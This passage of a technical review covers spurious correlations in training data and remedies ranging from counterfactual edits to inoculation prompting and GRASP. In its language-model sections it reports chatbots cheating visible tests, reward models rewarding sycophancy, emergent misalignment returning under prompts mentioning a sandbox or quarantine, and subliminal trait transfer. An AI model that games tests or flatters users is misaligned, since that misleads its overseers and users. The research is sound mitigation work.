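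Later researchers saw smaller and less consistent gains on text from other sources. Joshi and He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, traced this to the narrowness of the edits. For example, if "A man is sleeping" follows from the first sentence of a pair, an editor can turn it into a contradiction by writing "A man is not sleeping". The model learns from this that "not" matters. The editor could instead have written "A man is running" or "A woman is sleeping", but if few editors do so, the model gets little practice with verbs and nouns. Worse, "man" and "sleeping" now appear in both versions of the pair with different labels, so they look irrelevant in the training data. Any feature an edit leaves unchanged can therefore look spurious, even if it is a core feature.

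Joshi and He sorted edits by type, such as adding a negation or changing a quantity, and found that models trained on one type often did poorly on others. They also found that edits could strengthen an existing spurious correlation. For example, if editors usually create contradictions by adding "not", negation becomes an even better predictor of contradiction. Collecting more edits of the same type does not solve either problem, so they recommended more varied edits.

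### Generating counterexamples with a diffusion model

Editing by hand is slow, and few people can turn a photograph of a gull into one of a crow. Diffusion Driven Balancing, the method of Yazdan Parast and colleagues, uses an image generator instead. It changes the core feature and keeps the background:

1. Train an ordinary network and select the images in each class on which it has the lowest loss. These mostly belong to majority groups. Of the 1,300 landbirds selected in Waterbirds, 1,292 were on land.
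2. Teach the generator, Stable Diffusion, a new "word" for each class. The generator's own parameters stay fixed, and training adjusts only the list of numbers that represents the word, until the prompt "a photo of a [new word] bird" reproduces 20 to 40 example images.
3. Have a segmentation program outline the bird in each selected image.
4. Add noise inside the outline and let the generator replace it with a bird of the other class, using that class's new word. A landbird on land becomes a waterbird on land.
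5. Discard bad images.
6. Retrain the network on the original images and the new ones, giving the new ones extra weight.

Any of these programs can fail. The outline may miss the bird, or the generator may draw something that is not a bird. The method therefore keeps a new image only if it passes two tests that use the original network.

For an edited image, the network must first give the old class a lower probability than it gives that class on average in the training images. If an edit is meant to turn a landbird into a waterbird but the network still gives "landbird" as high a probability as before, the edit probably changed too little.

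The change towards the new class must also come from the edited area. With x for the original image, x′ for the new one and f for the network's score for the new class, the method adds up

ρ = Σ (x′ₖ − xₖ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x + t(x′ − x))/∂xₖ dt

over all pixels k inside the outline. The integral follows a gradual blend from the old image to the new one and measures how strongly the score responds to each pixel along the way. Multiplying by the change in the pixel gives its contribution to the new score. The method discards the image if ρ is below a threshold. This catches cases in which the generator has ruined the old bird without drawing a convincing new one, so that the old class becomes less likely for the wrong reason.

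| Dataset | Share of new images discarded | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, no discarding | Worst group, full method | Average, standard training | Average, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 38% | 74.6% | 91.3% | 93.0% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| CelebA | 59% | 42.2% | 81.7% | 85.8% | 96.0% | 87.3% |
| MetaShift | 54% | 67.0% | 80.6% | 81.2% | 73.9% | 81.3% |

Most of the gain came from the new images, and discarding bad ones added 0.6 to 4.1 points. On MetaShift, the generator often failed to turn a dog into a cat because the dog was tiny or missing from the photograph, and the tests removed 75% of these images. On CelebA, many of the failures were pictures of bald people or people in hats.

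Retraining the last layer on balanced data reached 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA in the same comparison, so the resource-intensive new images gave no clear advantage on those datasets, though they were more than eight points ahead on MetaShift. Their Waterbirds result is also sensitive to the number of images used to learn the new words. Worst-group accuracy was 93% with 30 images but about 90% with 10, 20 or 40, a larger difference than discarding bad images made.

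The method doesn't require anyone to identify the background as the cue, but someone must name the core feature so that the segmentation program knows what to outline. It also relies on each class having a clear majority. CelebA has about as many non-blond men as non-blond women, so choosing images with a low loss gave a mixture of both. Turning a dark-haired man blond creates a rare and useful example, but doing the same to a woman adds to a group that is already large. When the researchers used group labels to add the right images, worst-group accuracy rose to as much as 87.1%.

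Both tests depend on a network that may be biased. If it ignored birds, a perfect image of a waterbird on land would not change its prediction, and the method would discard the image. The tests can work on Waterbirds because an ordinary network uses the bird to some extent. Generated images may also share faint traces of the generator, and a network could learn that the background rule is reversed in images with these traces. The high accuracy on real test images suggests that this was not a serious problem here.

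### A comparison with very few counterexamples

Most of these results come from datasets with dozens or hundreds of minority examples. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), Delzer and Bender of TU Berlin compared five correction methods where such examples are much scarcer. For eight of their nine dataset versions, they used 800 training and 200 validation images, and made the cue so strong that a minority group had only eight training and two validation images.

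One of the five methods, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), adds counterexamples. It starts with a biased network and uses a diffusion model to edit each image until the network changes its answer. A teacher, who in practice would be a human expert, then checks each edited image. Suppose the task is to recognise smiles, and smiling people usually have a bold watermark on their photographs. If the diffusion model has only made the watermark bolder, the person is still not smiling, so the changed answer shows that the network relies on the watermark. CFKD adds this image to the training data with the label "not smiling". If the person now smiles, CFKD discards the image. It then trains the network's last layer on the enlarged dataset.

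The teacher has to recognise smiles but doesn't have to know about watermarks in advance. Unlike balancing, CFKD can also work when a minority group has no training examples.

The other four methods received correct group labels. Two of them, last-layer retraining on balanced data and group DRO, also appeared in the bird experiments. The other two, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, look for a direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the cue. P-ClArC removes that direction, and RR-ClArC trains the network to respond to it less. The table gives the mean of the four group accuracies, in percent. The cue is misleading for a small minority of each class in the symmetric versions and of only one class in the asymmetric versions.

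| Dataset (cue) | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Balanced last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric (watermark) | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond hair, symmetric (gender) | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
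| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Breast cancer, symmetric (hospital's colour tint) | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Breast cancer, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Ovarian follicles (size) | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD was best in six of the nine cases. In the asymmetric version of the breast cancer task, it did not change average accuracy, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

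The experiment favours CFKD because the method's teacher was a network trained on an unbiased version of the same data, which a developer with only the biased data would not have. A human expert could replace this network, but would have to judge four generated images for every original. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, so the study is less independent than its title suggests.

Balancing, by contrast, had only 32 images in total for most datasets, because Delzer and Bender took the balanced set from the training data to treat all methods alike. On the follicle task, which had 372 balanced images, last-layer retraining came within 1.2 points of CFKD. The test set for that task contained only about 150 images.

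The researchers then repeated the comparison without correct group labels, using a program called SpRAy to find the groups automatically. SpRAy clusters images by the areas that most influenced the network's decision. It produced no usable labels for four of the nine dataset versions, including both versions of the blond hair task. For the other five, finding good clusters took extensive tuning, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have done so. Choosing the settings was difficult even with correct labels, because with two validation images in a minority group, one changed prediction moves that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points.

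## Preparing fine-tuning data for language models

A chatbot writes free text instead of choosing a label, so a spurious cue in its fine-tuning data can change its answers on every subject, for instance by making them longer or more flattering.

### Spurious cues in preference pairs

Developers often fine-tune chatbots on human judgements. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one a person chose. From many such pairs, the developer trains a reward model, a network that gives any response a score. The usual formula turns the scores r₁ and r₂ of two responses into a probability:

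P(response 1 wins) = 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

A response that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being chosen over it. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The developer then trains the chatbot to write whatever responses the reward model scores highly.

Any property that is more common in winning responses can raise a reward model's score. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that the longer response wins 56–63% of the time in open preference datasets. The shorter response therefore wins in 37–44% of pairs, whereas the two minority groups in Waterbirds make up only 5% of the data. Even so, reward models learn a strong correlation between length and score from this mild imbalance. Fazla and Hashemi's inequality may explain why. If it applies to pairs, a cue that agrees with the label 60% of the time can dominate early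 training only if it is more than five times as strong as the core feature. Length may well be that strong, because it is far easier to detect than accuracy.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five such cues: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each cue, a language model rewrote a response to each of 100 questions to strengthen the cue, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions had therefore been rewritten, and they differed mainly in the cue. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the scores of four reward models.

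The reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, the presence of a cue correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models'. However, a strong preference is not necessarily a mistake. The reward models favoured responses with lists in 89.5% of pairs, and people favoured them at about the same rate.

In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, when only one response contained a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models disagreed with people about jargon more than half the time, so a small imbalance in the data can accompany a large error.

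Reward models can also favour agreement with a user's mistakes. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models switched to it on 22–55% of the questions they had judged correctly without the suggestion.

Better instructions for judges may not remove spurious cues from preference data. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model chose between responses using written principles that explicitly discourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them. A reward model fitted to these choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

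### Adding pairs that contradict the cue

The usual remedy is to collect more pairs and discard those that show an unwanted bias. *Patterning in Practice* describes a team that selected 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million to train reward models less sensitive to length and formatting.

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added counterexamples, as other researchers had done for classifiers. They looked for pairs in which neither response contained a given cue, and had GPT-4o rewrite the losing response to include it. The original winner remained the winner, so the cue now appeared only on the losing side. They then trained the existing reward models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. The average conceals large differences between the cues:

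| Cue | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The method helped most with cues that the reward models had overvalued. The models had favoured lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often than people did, so training against these cues pushed them further from human judgement. Developers should therefore measure what people prefer before adding counterexamples. The smaller changes in the table are uncertain because there were only 100 questions per cue.

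Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, proposed a method called Crome that does not require a list of spurious cues. A language model first names the properties that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance. The method then adds two kinds of pairs:

- **Pairs that differ in quality.** The language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of these properties, and the better version wins.
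- **Ties.** The method attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the reward model learns to give both the same score, even if one is longer or better formatted.

Before training, Crome discards new pairs that an ordinary reward model already judges correctly and confidently. The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. These gains reflect better judgement overall, but they don't measure how much the reward model still relies on any particular cue. The reward model learns from the ties to ignore length when both answers are irrelevant, but it may not ignore length when both are relevant. If the language model treats a superficial property as a sign of quality, the new pairs will reinforce that error.

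Suppressing one cue can also increase reliance on another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated this by changing the reward itself:

new reward = old reward − λ × (number of tokens)/100

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A small chatbot trained on the new reward wrote shorter answers, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy did not change.

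This experiment did not use cleaned data, but the same problem could arise with a reward model trained on cleaned pairs. Developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of responses, whereas the chatbot learns to write new ones that score as highly as possible. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on the fixed set can show whether a correction succeeded or moved the bias elsewhere. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with the evidence needed to tell. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train a chatbot or select responses, then checking the resulting responses for length, confidence and sycophancy together.

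### Inoculation prompting

Some fine-tuning datasets pair each prompt with a single response for the model to imitate. If every response shows an unwanted behaviour, there are no clean examples to keep. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) leave the responses unchanged and rewrite the prompts to ask for the unwanted behaviour.

Suppose the training responses are computer programs that pass one visible test by cheating. The developer adds an instruction to write code that passes only that test to every training prompt, and leaves it out of prompts in later use. The idea is that the model learns to cheat when instructed to and is less likely to cheat otherwise, while still learning the programming language from the same examples.

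Wichers and colleagues sketch a simple model of the effect:

T_after − T_before = k(T_data − T_prompt)

T_before and T_after are the levels of a trait under ordinary prompts, before and after training. T_data is its level in the training responses, and T_prompt is its level when the model is given the inoculation prompt before training. The factor k is the share of the change that carries over from inoculation prompts to ordinary ones.

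For example, a trait measured from 0 to 100 might have T_before = 10, T_data = 90 and k = 1. Training with ordinary prompts raises the trait by 80 points, to 90. If an inoculation prompt already raises the trait to 80 before training, training with that prompt adds only 10 points, and the trait ends at 20 under ordinary prompts. A developer can therefore compare candidate prompts on the model before fine-tuning and choose the one that produces the most unwanted behaviour.

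The formula also predicts that the model will learn less of a wanted trait if the prompt draws out that trait too. Wichers and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on responses with two traits. When the responses were playful and brief, asking for brevity during training removed almost all the brevity and kept most of the playfulness. When the responses were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy, since playful answers tend to be empathetic.

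### The restaurant-review test

Wichers and colleagues also applied the method to a classic spurious correlation. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small chatbot, to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each review came with tags for the topics it mentioned, such as food, service or ambiance. They selected the training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4 and all others had 0, 1 or 2. In the test set, reviews that mentioned ambiance had the lower ratings, so a model that relied on mentions of ambiance would score badly.

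Every positive review in the training set mentions ambiance and no negative review does, so two of the four groups are empty. The groups therefore cannot be balanced, and there are no counterexamples to identify with a difficulty score.

The inoculation prompts described the cue, for example by stating that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment than others. Averaged over at least ten runs, the best of six such prompts recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. Training with even the worst of them worked substantially better than training with ordinary prompts and adding a corrective instruction at test time. Prompts that named an irrelevant topic, such as shoe size, did much worse, so the benefit came from describing the right cue.

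The prompts that made the untrained model rely most on ambiance were also the most effective in training, with a correlation of 0.90. In three other experiments, on cheating code, sycophancy and toxic replies, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69. The method also worked when the cue was food and the reviews had no topic tags.

Inoculation has several limits:

- **The developer has to know the cue** and be able to describe it.
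- **Small changes in wording can matter.** In the sycophancy experiment, replacing "Behave" with "Respond" at the start of the prompt made it much less effective.
- **The model has to respond to the prompt.** *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts asking for harmful behaviour often failed to produce it, possibly because the model refused.
- **Longer training may weaken the effect**, as preliminary experiments by Wichers and colleagues suggest.

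The model can also still show the behaviour when prompted to. When the test prompt included an instruction to rely on ambiance, the inoculated review model did so more than an ordinarily trained one.

Later studies found that the behaviour could return without an explicit request. They examined emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculated versions of GPT-4.1 seemed safer in standard tests but still gave misaligned answers under some other prompts, including a harmless one about matching the tone of a post.

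*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) measured a similar effect in a variant that marks unsafe training examples with prompts placing the model in an environment named by an invented token. Such inoculation prompts can create accidental triggers. Just mentioning a quarantine, sandbox or simulation in a test prompt raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to between 0.38 and 0.51 on familiar kinds of question, and from 0.17 to between 0.27 and 0.37 on others. Prompts that negated the training instruction often produced misaligned behaviour too.

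If only some responses show the unwanted trait, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) recommends using the inoculation prompt for those responses and a variety of ordinary prompts for the clean ones. Compared with inoculating every example, this made the unwanted trait appear less without the inoculation prompt and preserved more of the wanted trait. Repeating the clean examples more often helped further. Treating bad examples as clean did much more harm than treating clean examples as bad, so a developer who is unsure about an example should inoculate it.

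### Training a model on its own consistent answers

Consistency training trains a model to give similar answers across different samples or wordings of a prompt. Developers don't need to describe the cue to use it. For example, a developer can generate three answers to each question, keep the one in which the model is most confident, and fine-tune the model on the answers kept. Other versions keep an answer only if it also appears when the model reasons step by step or uses a different format.

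In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven consistency training methods on models that had already learned the spurious link between ambiance and positive sentiment. Before consistency training, these models followed the link on about 40% of the test reviews that contradicted it. Reliance on the link fell in 86 of 173 runs, about half, so there was no systematic effect. In ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, reliance fell in nine, by 25.5 percentage points on average, but the runs at this size used only one random seed.

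The methods did worse on sycophancy. Africa and Mani first fine-tuned models on arithmetic conversations in which the user's answer was always correct, so the spurious rule "agree with the user" fit every training example. Agreement with wrong answers fell after consistency training in only 43 of 174 runs.

A model that relies on a spurious rule can apply it consistently, so agreement between its answers is not evidence that they are right. Using an independent reward model to select the answers did not help either, as reliance on ambiance fell in 8 of 20 runs and sycophancy in only 2. Models that already had general training on human preferences fared better with the main methods, and their sycophancy barely changed on average.

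### Blocking the correlation in the weight changes

A spurious correlation also affects how fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, use these changes to find the correlation and then train again without it. Their method, GRASP, leaves the data untouched:

1. Fine-tune the model in the usual way, using a common technique called LoRA that stores the changes to each weight matrix separately.
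2. In each matrix of changes, find the strongest single pattern, uvᵀ. The vector v describes what the pattern responds to in the input, and u describes its effect on the output.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model and start again from the original. At every training step, remove the part of the gradient g that lies along this pattern:

g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ

This prevents training from strengthening the pattern but keeps whatever the original model already knew about it. The method assumes that the spurious feature pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, while a varied task pushes them in many directions. Under this assumption, the match between the pattern found and the true spurious one is at least

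1 − 2M/(A√r) − (a term that shrinks as the dataset grows)

where 1 is a perfect match, A is the average strength of the spurious push, M is the strength of the task's average push, and r is the number of directions over which the task spreads. If the spurious push is five times as strong as the task's and r = 16, the guaranteed match is 1 − 2/(5 × 4) = 0.9, ignoring the last term. If the two are equally strong and r = 4, it is 1 − 2/2 = 0. The guarantee is then empty, because no match can be worse than zero.

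More data cannot fix this, since only the last term depends on dataset size. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues regard the empty guarantee as appropriate when a feature goes naturally with the task and should be kept. But step 2 always finds a strongest pattern, and step 3 blocks it even if it belongs to the task. They suggest developers inspect the pattern before deciding whether to remove it.

They tested the method on three datasets. The percentages of misaligned answers leave out incoherent ones.

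| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted effect | Ordinary training | GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Right-leaning financial posts | Probability of a right-leaning answer on other topics | 47.3% | 39.7% | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

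For the first two datasets, the intended task was to write insecure code or bad advice, and the task score measures how well the model learned to do this. The financial results are more realistic but less impressive. Both kinds of training made the model worse on both measures than it was before fine-tuning, when it gave right-leaning answers with a probability of 33.6% and scored 1.69 for its financial content.

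GRASP requires a second training run, but unlike inoculation prompting, it does not require anyone to name the cue. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues did not test GRASP on the restaurant reviews. Rating sentiment from 0 to 4 is a narrower task than writing code or giving financial advice, so the guarantee might be weak for that task.

### Traits without a visible trace

Filtering fine-tuning data by content works only if harmful examples look different from harmless ones. This condition fails in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. A teacher model with some trait generates training data, and a student model fine-tuned on the data acquires the trait, although the data contain no visible reference to it. Checking each example for the trait would therefore reveal nothing to remove.

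How often this transfer happens is less clear. Africa and Mani tried to produce it in 25 runs with five models, and fewer than 20% of the runs showed a measurable change in preference. This is weak evidence about hidden transfer, however, because the trait was explicit in their training examples, which asked for a favourite animal and gave "owl" as the answer.

Wichers and colleagues cite another 2025 study, by Tan and colleagues, in which inoculation prompting reduced subliminal transfer. An inoculation prompt can work without anyone finding the trait in the data, but the developer has to suspect which trait the teacher model might pass on.

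## Can a dataset be freed of every spurious correlation?

Each method described so far weakens one or a few cues. A more ambitious aim would be to create a dataset with no spurious correlations. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue that developers of language models cannot achieve this by balancing their data, and that they shouldn't want to. Their argument depends on which correlations count as spurious.

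### Competing definitions

Researchers who study language data use the word "spurious" in at least three senses. Some apply it to correlations with no causal basis. In SNLI, for instance, the words "cat" and "sleeping" go with contradictions only because of how people wrote the sentence pairs. Others apply it to correlations that hold in one dataset and fail elsewhere. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, apply it to every correlation between a single word and a label. The three definitions give different verdicts on two familiar cues:

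| A correlation is spurious if it | "Not" as a sign of contradiction | "Amazing" as a sign of a positive review |
|---|---|---|
| has no causal basis | Unclear: negation is a normal way to contradict a sentence, but annotators may overuse it | Not spurious: people use the word to praise films |
| does not generalise | Spurious if the new sentence pairs use negation differently | Depends on how many new reviews are sarcastic or contain "not amazing" |
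| links a single word to a label | Spurious | Spurious |

Both cues can mislead a model, because "The man is not awake" follows from "The man is asleep", and "an amazing waste of two hours" is not praise. But people can disagree about whether there is a good reason for a correlation, or how often it must fail before it counts as spurious. The single-word definition avoids these disagreements, because a program can check it by counting.

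### Every word as a possible cue

Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if no single feature gives any information about the label:

P(y | word) = 1/(number of labels), for every word and every label y

They argue that competent speakers work out the sentiment of a review from how its words combine, so a test of language understanding should not reward a model for spotting "amazing". They also accept that the word is useful to a developer who only wants to classify film reviews accurately.

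Real datasets do not meet this condition, and collecting more data does not help. Suppose someone draws reviews from a perfectly balanced source but, whenever "amazing" appears in a negative review, discards it with probability r. Among the remaining reviews with the word, the positive share is

1/(2 − r)

which is 0.556 for r = 0.2. This share stays the same however many reviews the person collects, but the deviation from 0.5 becomes easier to detect. The usual test statistic is

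z = (p̂ − 0.5)/√(0.25/n)

where p̂ is the observed share and n is the number of reviews with the word. A share of 0.556 gives z = 1.1 for 100 reviews and 11.1 for 10,000. A strict test that allows for the 28,000 different words in SNLI requires a value of about 5, which "amazing" would reach after roughly 2,000 appearances. Larger datasets therefore contain more statistically significant correlations, even if none of the correlations is stronger.

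A significant correlation may have little effect on a model, so Gardner and colleagues measured the effect. For each label, they gave a trained model one word at a time and compared its predictions for the 50 words most clearly linked to the label with those for the 50 least clearly linked. On SNLI, the model assigned the label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the most clearly linked words. On a much smaller dataset, the difference was 2 points. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, and a model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

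They also worked out that, under strong assumptions about independence, the only practical way to remove such links by editing examples is for the edits to change the label about half the time. In a set of edited yes/no questions, the median rate was 43%, and almost no word had a significant link to the answer afterwards. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the links looked much the same as before. A likely reason is that an editor who makes a negative review positive adds words such as "amazing", which recreates the original correlation.

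### The argument from combinations of words

Schwartz and Stanovsky start from the single-word definition and extend it:

1. Any word can mislead a model in some context, so every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious.
2. The same is true of combinations. "Very good" is positive but "not very good" is negative, and sarcasm can reverse a whole sentence.
3. Removing all spurious correlations therefore requires balancing combinations of words as well as single words.
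4. Balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text removes all connection between texts and labels, so a model has nothing to learn.

Balancing a dataset too little leaves spurious correlations in it, but balancing it too much removes the information a model needs to learn the task. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some level of balancing avoids both problems and whether any procedure could find it.

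They illustrate the third premise with a training set of four phrases:

| Training phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words appears once in a positive phrase and once in a negative one, so no single word predicts the sentiment. A model can still reach perfect training accuracy by memorising the four pairs. It will classify "not very good" as positive, because it contains "very good", and it will have no basis for classifying "good", which contains none of the pairs. A model that has learned what "not" means would classify both correctly, but the training data do not favour it over the model that memorised the pairs.

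The fourth premise rests on XOR, a function of two binary inputs that equals 1 when the inputs differ:

| Input | Correct label | Label added to balance the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two inputs together determine the correct label, but either one alone gives no information about it. To balance the pairs, a developer would have to add a copy of each pair with the opposite label. Each pair would then appear equally often with 0 and 1, and no model could exceed 50% accuracy.

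The two examples differ in an important way. In XOR, the pair is the whole input, so balancing it means adding four wrong labels. The phrases can be extended with correct labels instead. Adding "good", "bad", "not very good" and "not very bad" keeps every single word balanced, and "very good" and "very bad" now appear once with each sentiment. Memorising these pairs no longer works, but the meaning of "not" still fits all eight phrases. Balancing some combinations can therefore leave plenty to learn, as long as longer texts are available to supply the context. (Schwartz and Stanovsky assume that balancing is the last step in building a dataset, after which nobody can add longer texts.)

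Premise 4 is true, but it covers combinations that determine the label, which are core features by the usual definition. Balancing these in Waterbirds would mean labelling half the gulls as landbirds. No developer sets out to do this, although Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that adversarial filtering such as AFLite would eventually have the same effect if developers kept repeating it with stronger models.

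As evidence of such an arms race, they list filtered datasets that larger models soon mastered. On HellaSWAG, a test of common sense, accuracy rose from 47% to 93%. They take this as a sign that the models found subtler spurious correlations, but a model that understood the texts better would also score higher.

### Useful defaults

Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that some of these correlations are worth learning. Writers leave most of what they mean unstated, and readers fill the gaps with defaults. Someone who asks who the president of the United States is usually means the current one, not one in a television series. People are usually happy to receive a gift, although an unwanted gift can disappoint. If a developer balanced the data so that gifts pleased people only half the time, a model could not learn to expect that the recipient was happy when a text doesn't mention the reaction.

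Defaults also cause errors. Schwartz and Stanovsky tested a sentiment classifier on the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." It labelled the sentence "positive" with 99.99% confidence, although the surprise could equally have been a disappointment. They would prefer a model that declines to answer or requests more information in such cases. They make an exception for social stereotypes, such as links between professions and gender, and see good reason to keep models from learning them.

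Balancing can remove some harmful correlations and improve generalisation. Gardner and colleagues found support for this in the SNLI dataset, where a subset of ambiguous examples had far fewer significant word correlations than a random subset of the same size. Earlier researchers had selected the ambiguous examples by how a model behaved on them during training.

A developer can also set a more modest goal and remove only the cues that are likely to change. Ye and colleagues call features spurious because their links with the labels tend to change when the data come from a different source. By this standard, a developer can keep "amazing" in the training data of a model that will only classify film reviews, but must remove a hospital's metal token if other hospitals will use the network. This makes the task finite, but the developer has to predict how future data will differ. Jacob Eisenstein,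 whose 2022 paper Schwartz and Stanovsky summarise, concluded that identifying the harmful correlations takes knowledge of the subject as well as word counts.

### When correcting one cue strengthens another

Even a short list of cues can be hard to deal with, because a network that loses one cue may rely more on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built the UrbanCars dataset to test this. Each image shows a car in front of a background, such as an alley or a forest road, with an object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each independently match the type of car in 95% of the training images, so both match in 90.25%, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%.

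The last three columns give the difference, in percentage points, between a network's average accuracy, weighted by these frequencies, and its accuracy on images in which one or both cues were misleading.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Subsampling by background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
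| Subsampling by object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Subsampling by both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Group DRO with both labels | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

Balancing the backgrounds eliminated the loss from misleading backgrounds but more than tripled the loss from misleading objects. Balancing the objects nearly quadrupled the loss from misleading backgrounds. This is probably because subsampling leaves the network far fewer examples from which to learn that the other cue is unreliable. Balancing the four combinations of car and background leaves 800 of the 8,000 images, and the object still matches the car in 95% of them, so the number of images with a misleading object falls from 400 to about 40.

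When the researchers balanced the backgrounds, accuracy on images in which both cues were misleading still rose from 28.4% to 56.8%. A developer who looked only at these hardest images would have seen a large improvement and missed that the model now relied more on the object.

Methods that find the minority examples automatically had the same problem. When the first network in Just Train Twice trained for one pass, the method reduced reliance on the background and slightly increased reliance on the object. When it trained for two passes, the effects reversed. The network learns the background first, so its early mistakes are mostly images with misleading backgrounds. By the second pass, it has also begun to use the object, which changes the mistakes it makes.

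Li and colleagues report the same pattern on ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a watermark to every test image cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. The watermark also raised carton accuracy by 30 points in a network whose last layer the researchers had retrained, and by 36 points after they edited textures or backgrounds to make the network less sensitive to them. This is weaker evidence than the UrbanCars results because ImageNet has only 50 validation images of cartons, so the extra 6 points correspond to three images.

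A later paper, *MiMu* (2025), added cues to a nine-class version of ImageNet instead of removing them, and found that networks relied heavily on backgrounds and only weakly on watermarks. With both cues in the training data, performance was between the results for each cue alone, which the paper attributes to less reliance on the background. If a weak cue can reduce reliance on a strong one, removing the weak cue could make networks rely more on the strong one. Lamparth and colleagues may have seen a similar shift when they penalised long answers and the chatbots became more confident.

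### Using a cue that no longer correlates with the label

A network may use spurious cues even if a developer knows every one and has made each statistically independent of the label. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) distinguishes between statistical skew, an imbalance in the number of examples, and geometric skew, which depends on where the examples lie.

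Oversampling Waterbirds removes the statistical skew. However, the repeated images of waterbirds on land lie exactly where the originals do, so the maximum-margin boundary does not move. The core features of a few images are easier to separate than those of many, in the sense that a classifier can do it with smaller parameters. Let M be the size of the parameters needed to separate the minority examples by their core features, and A the size needed for all the examples. If the cue takes the values +1 and −1, the weight w_s that the classifier gives it satisfies

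1 − 2√(M/A) ≤ w_s ≤ A/M − 1

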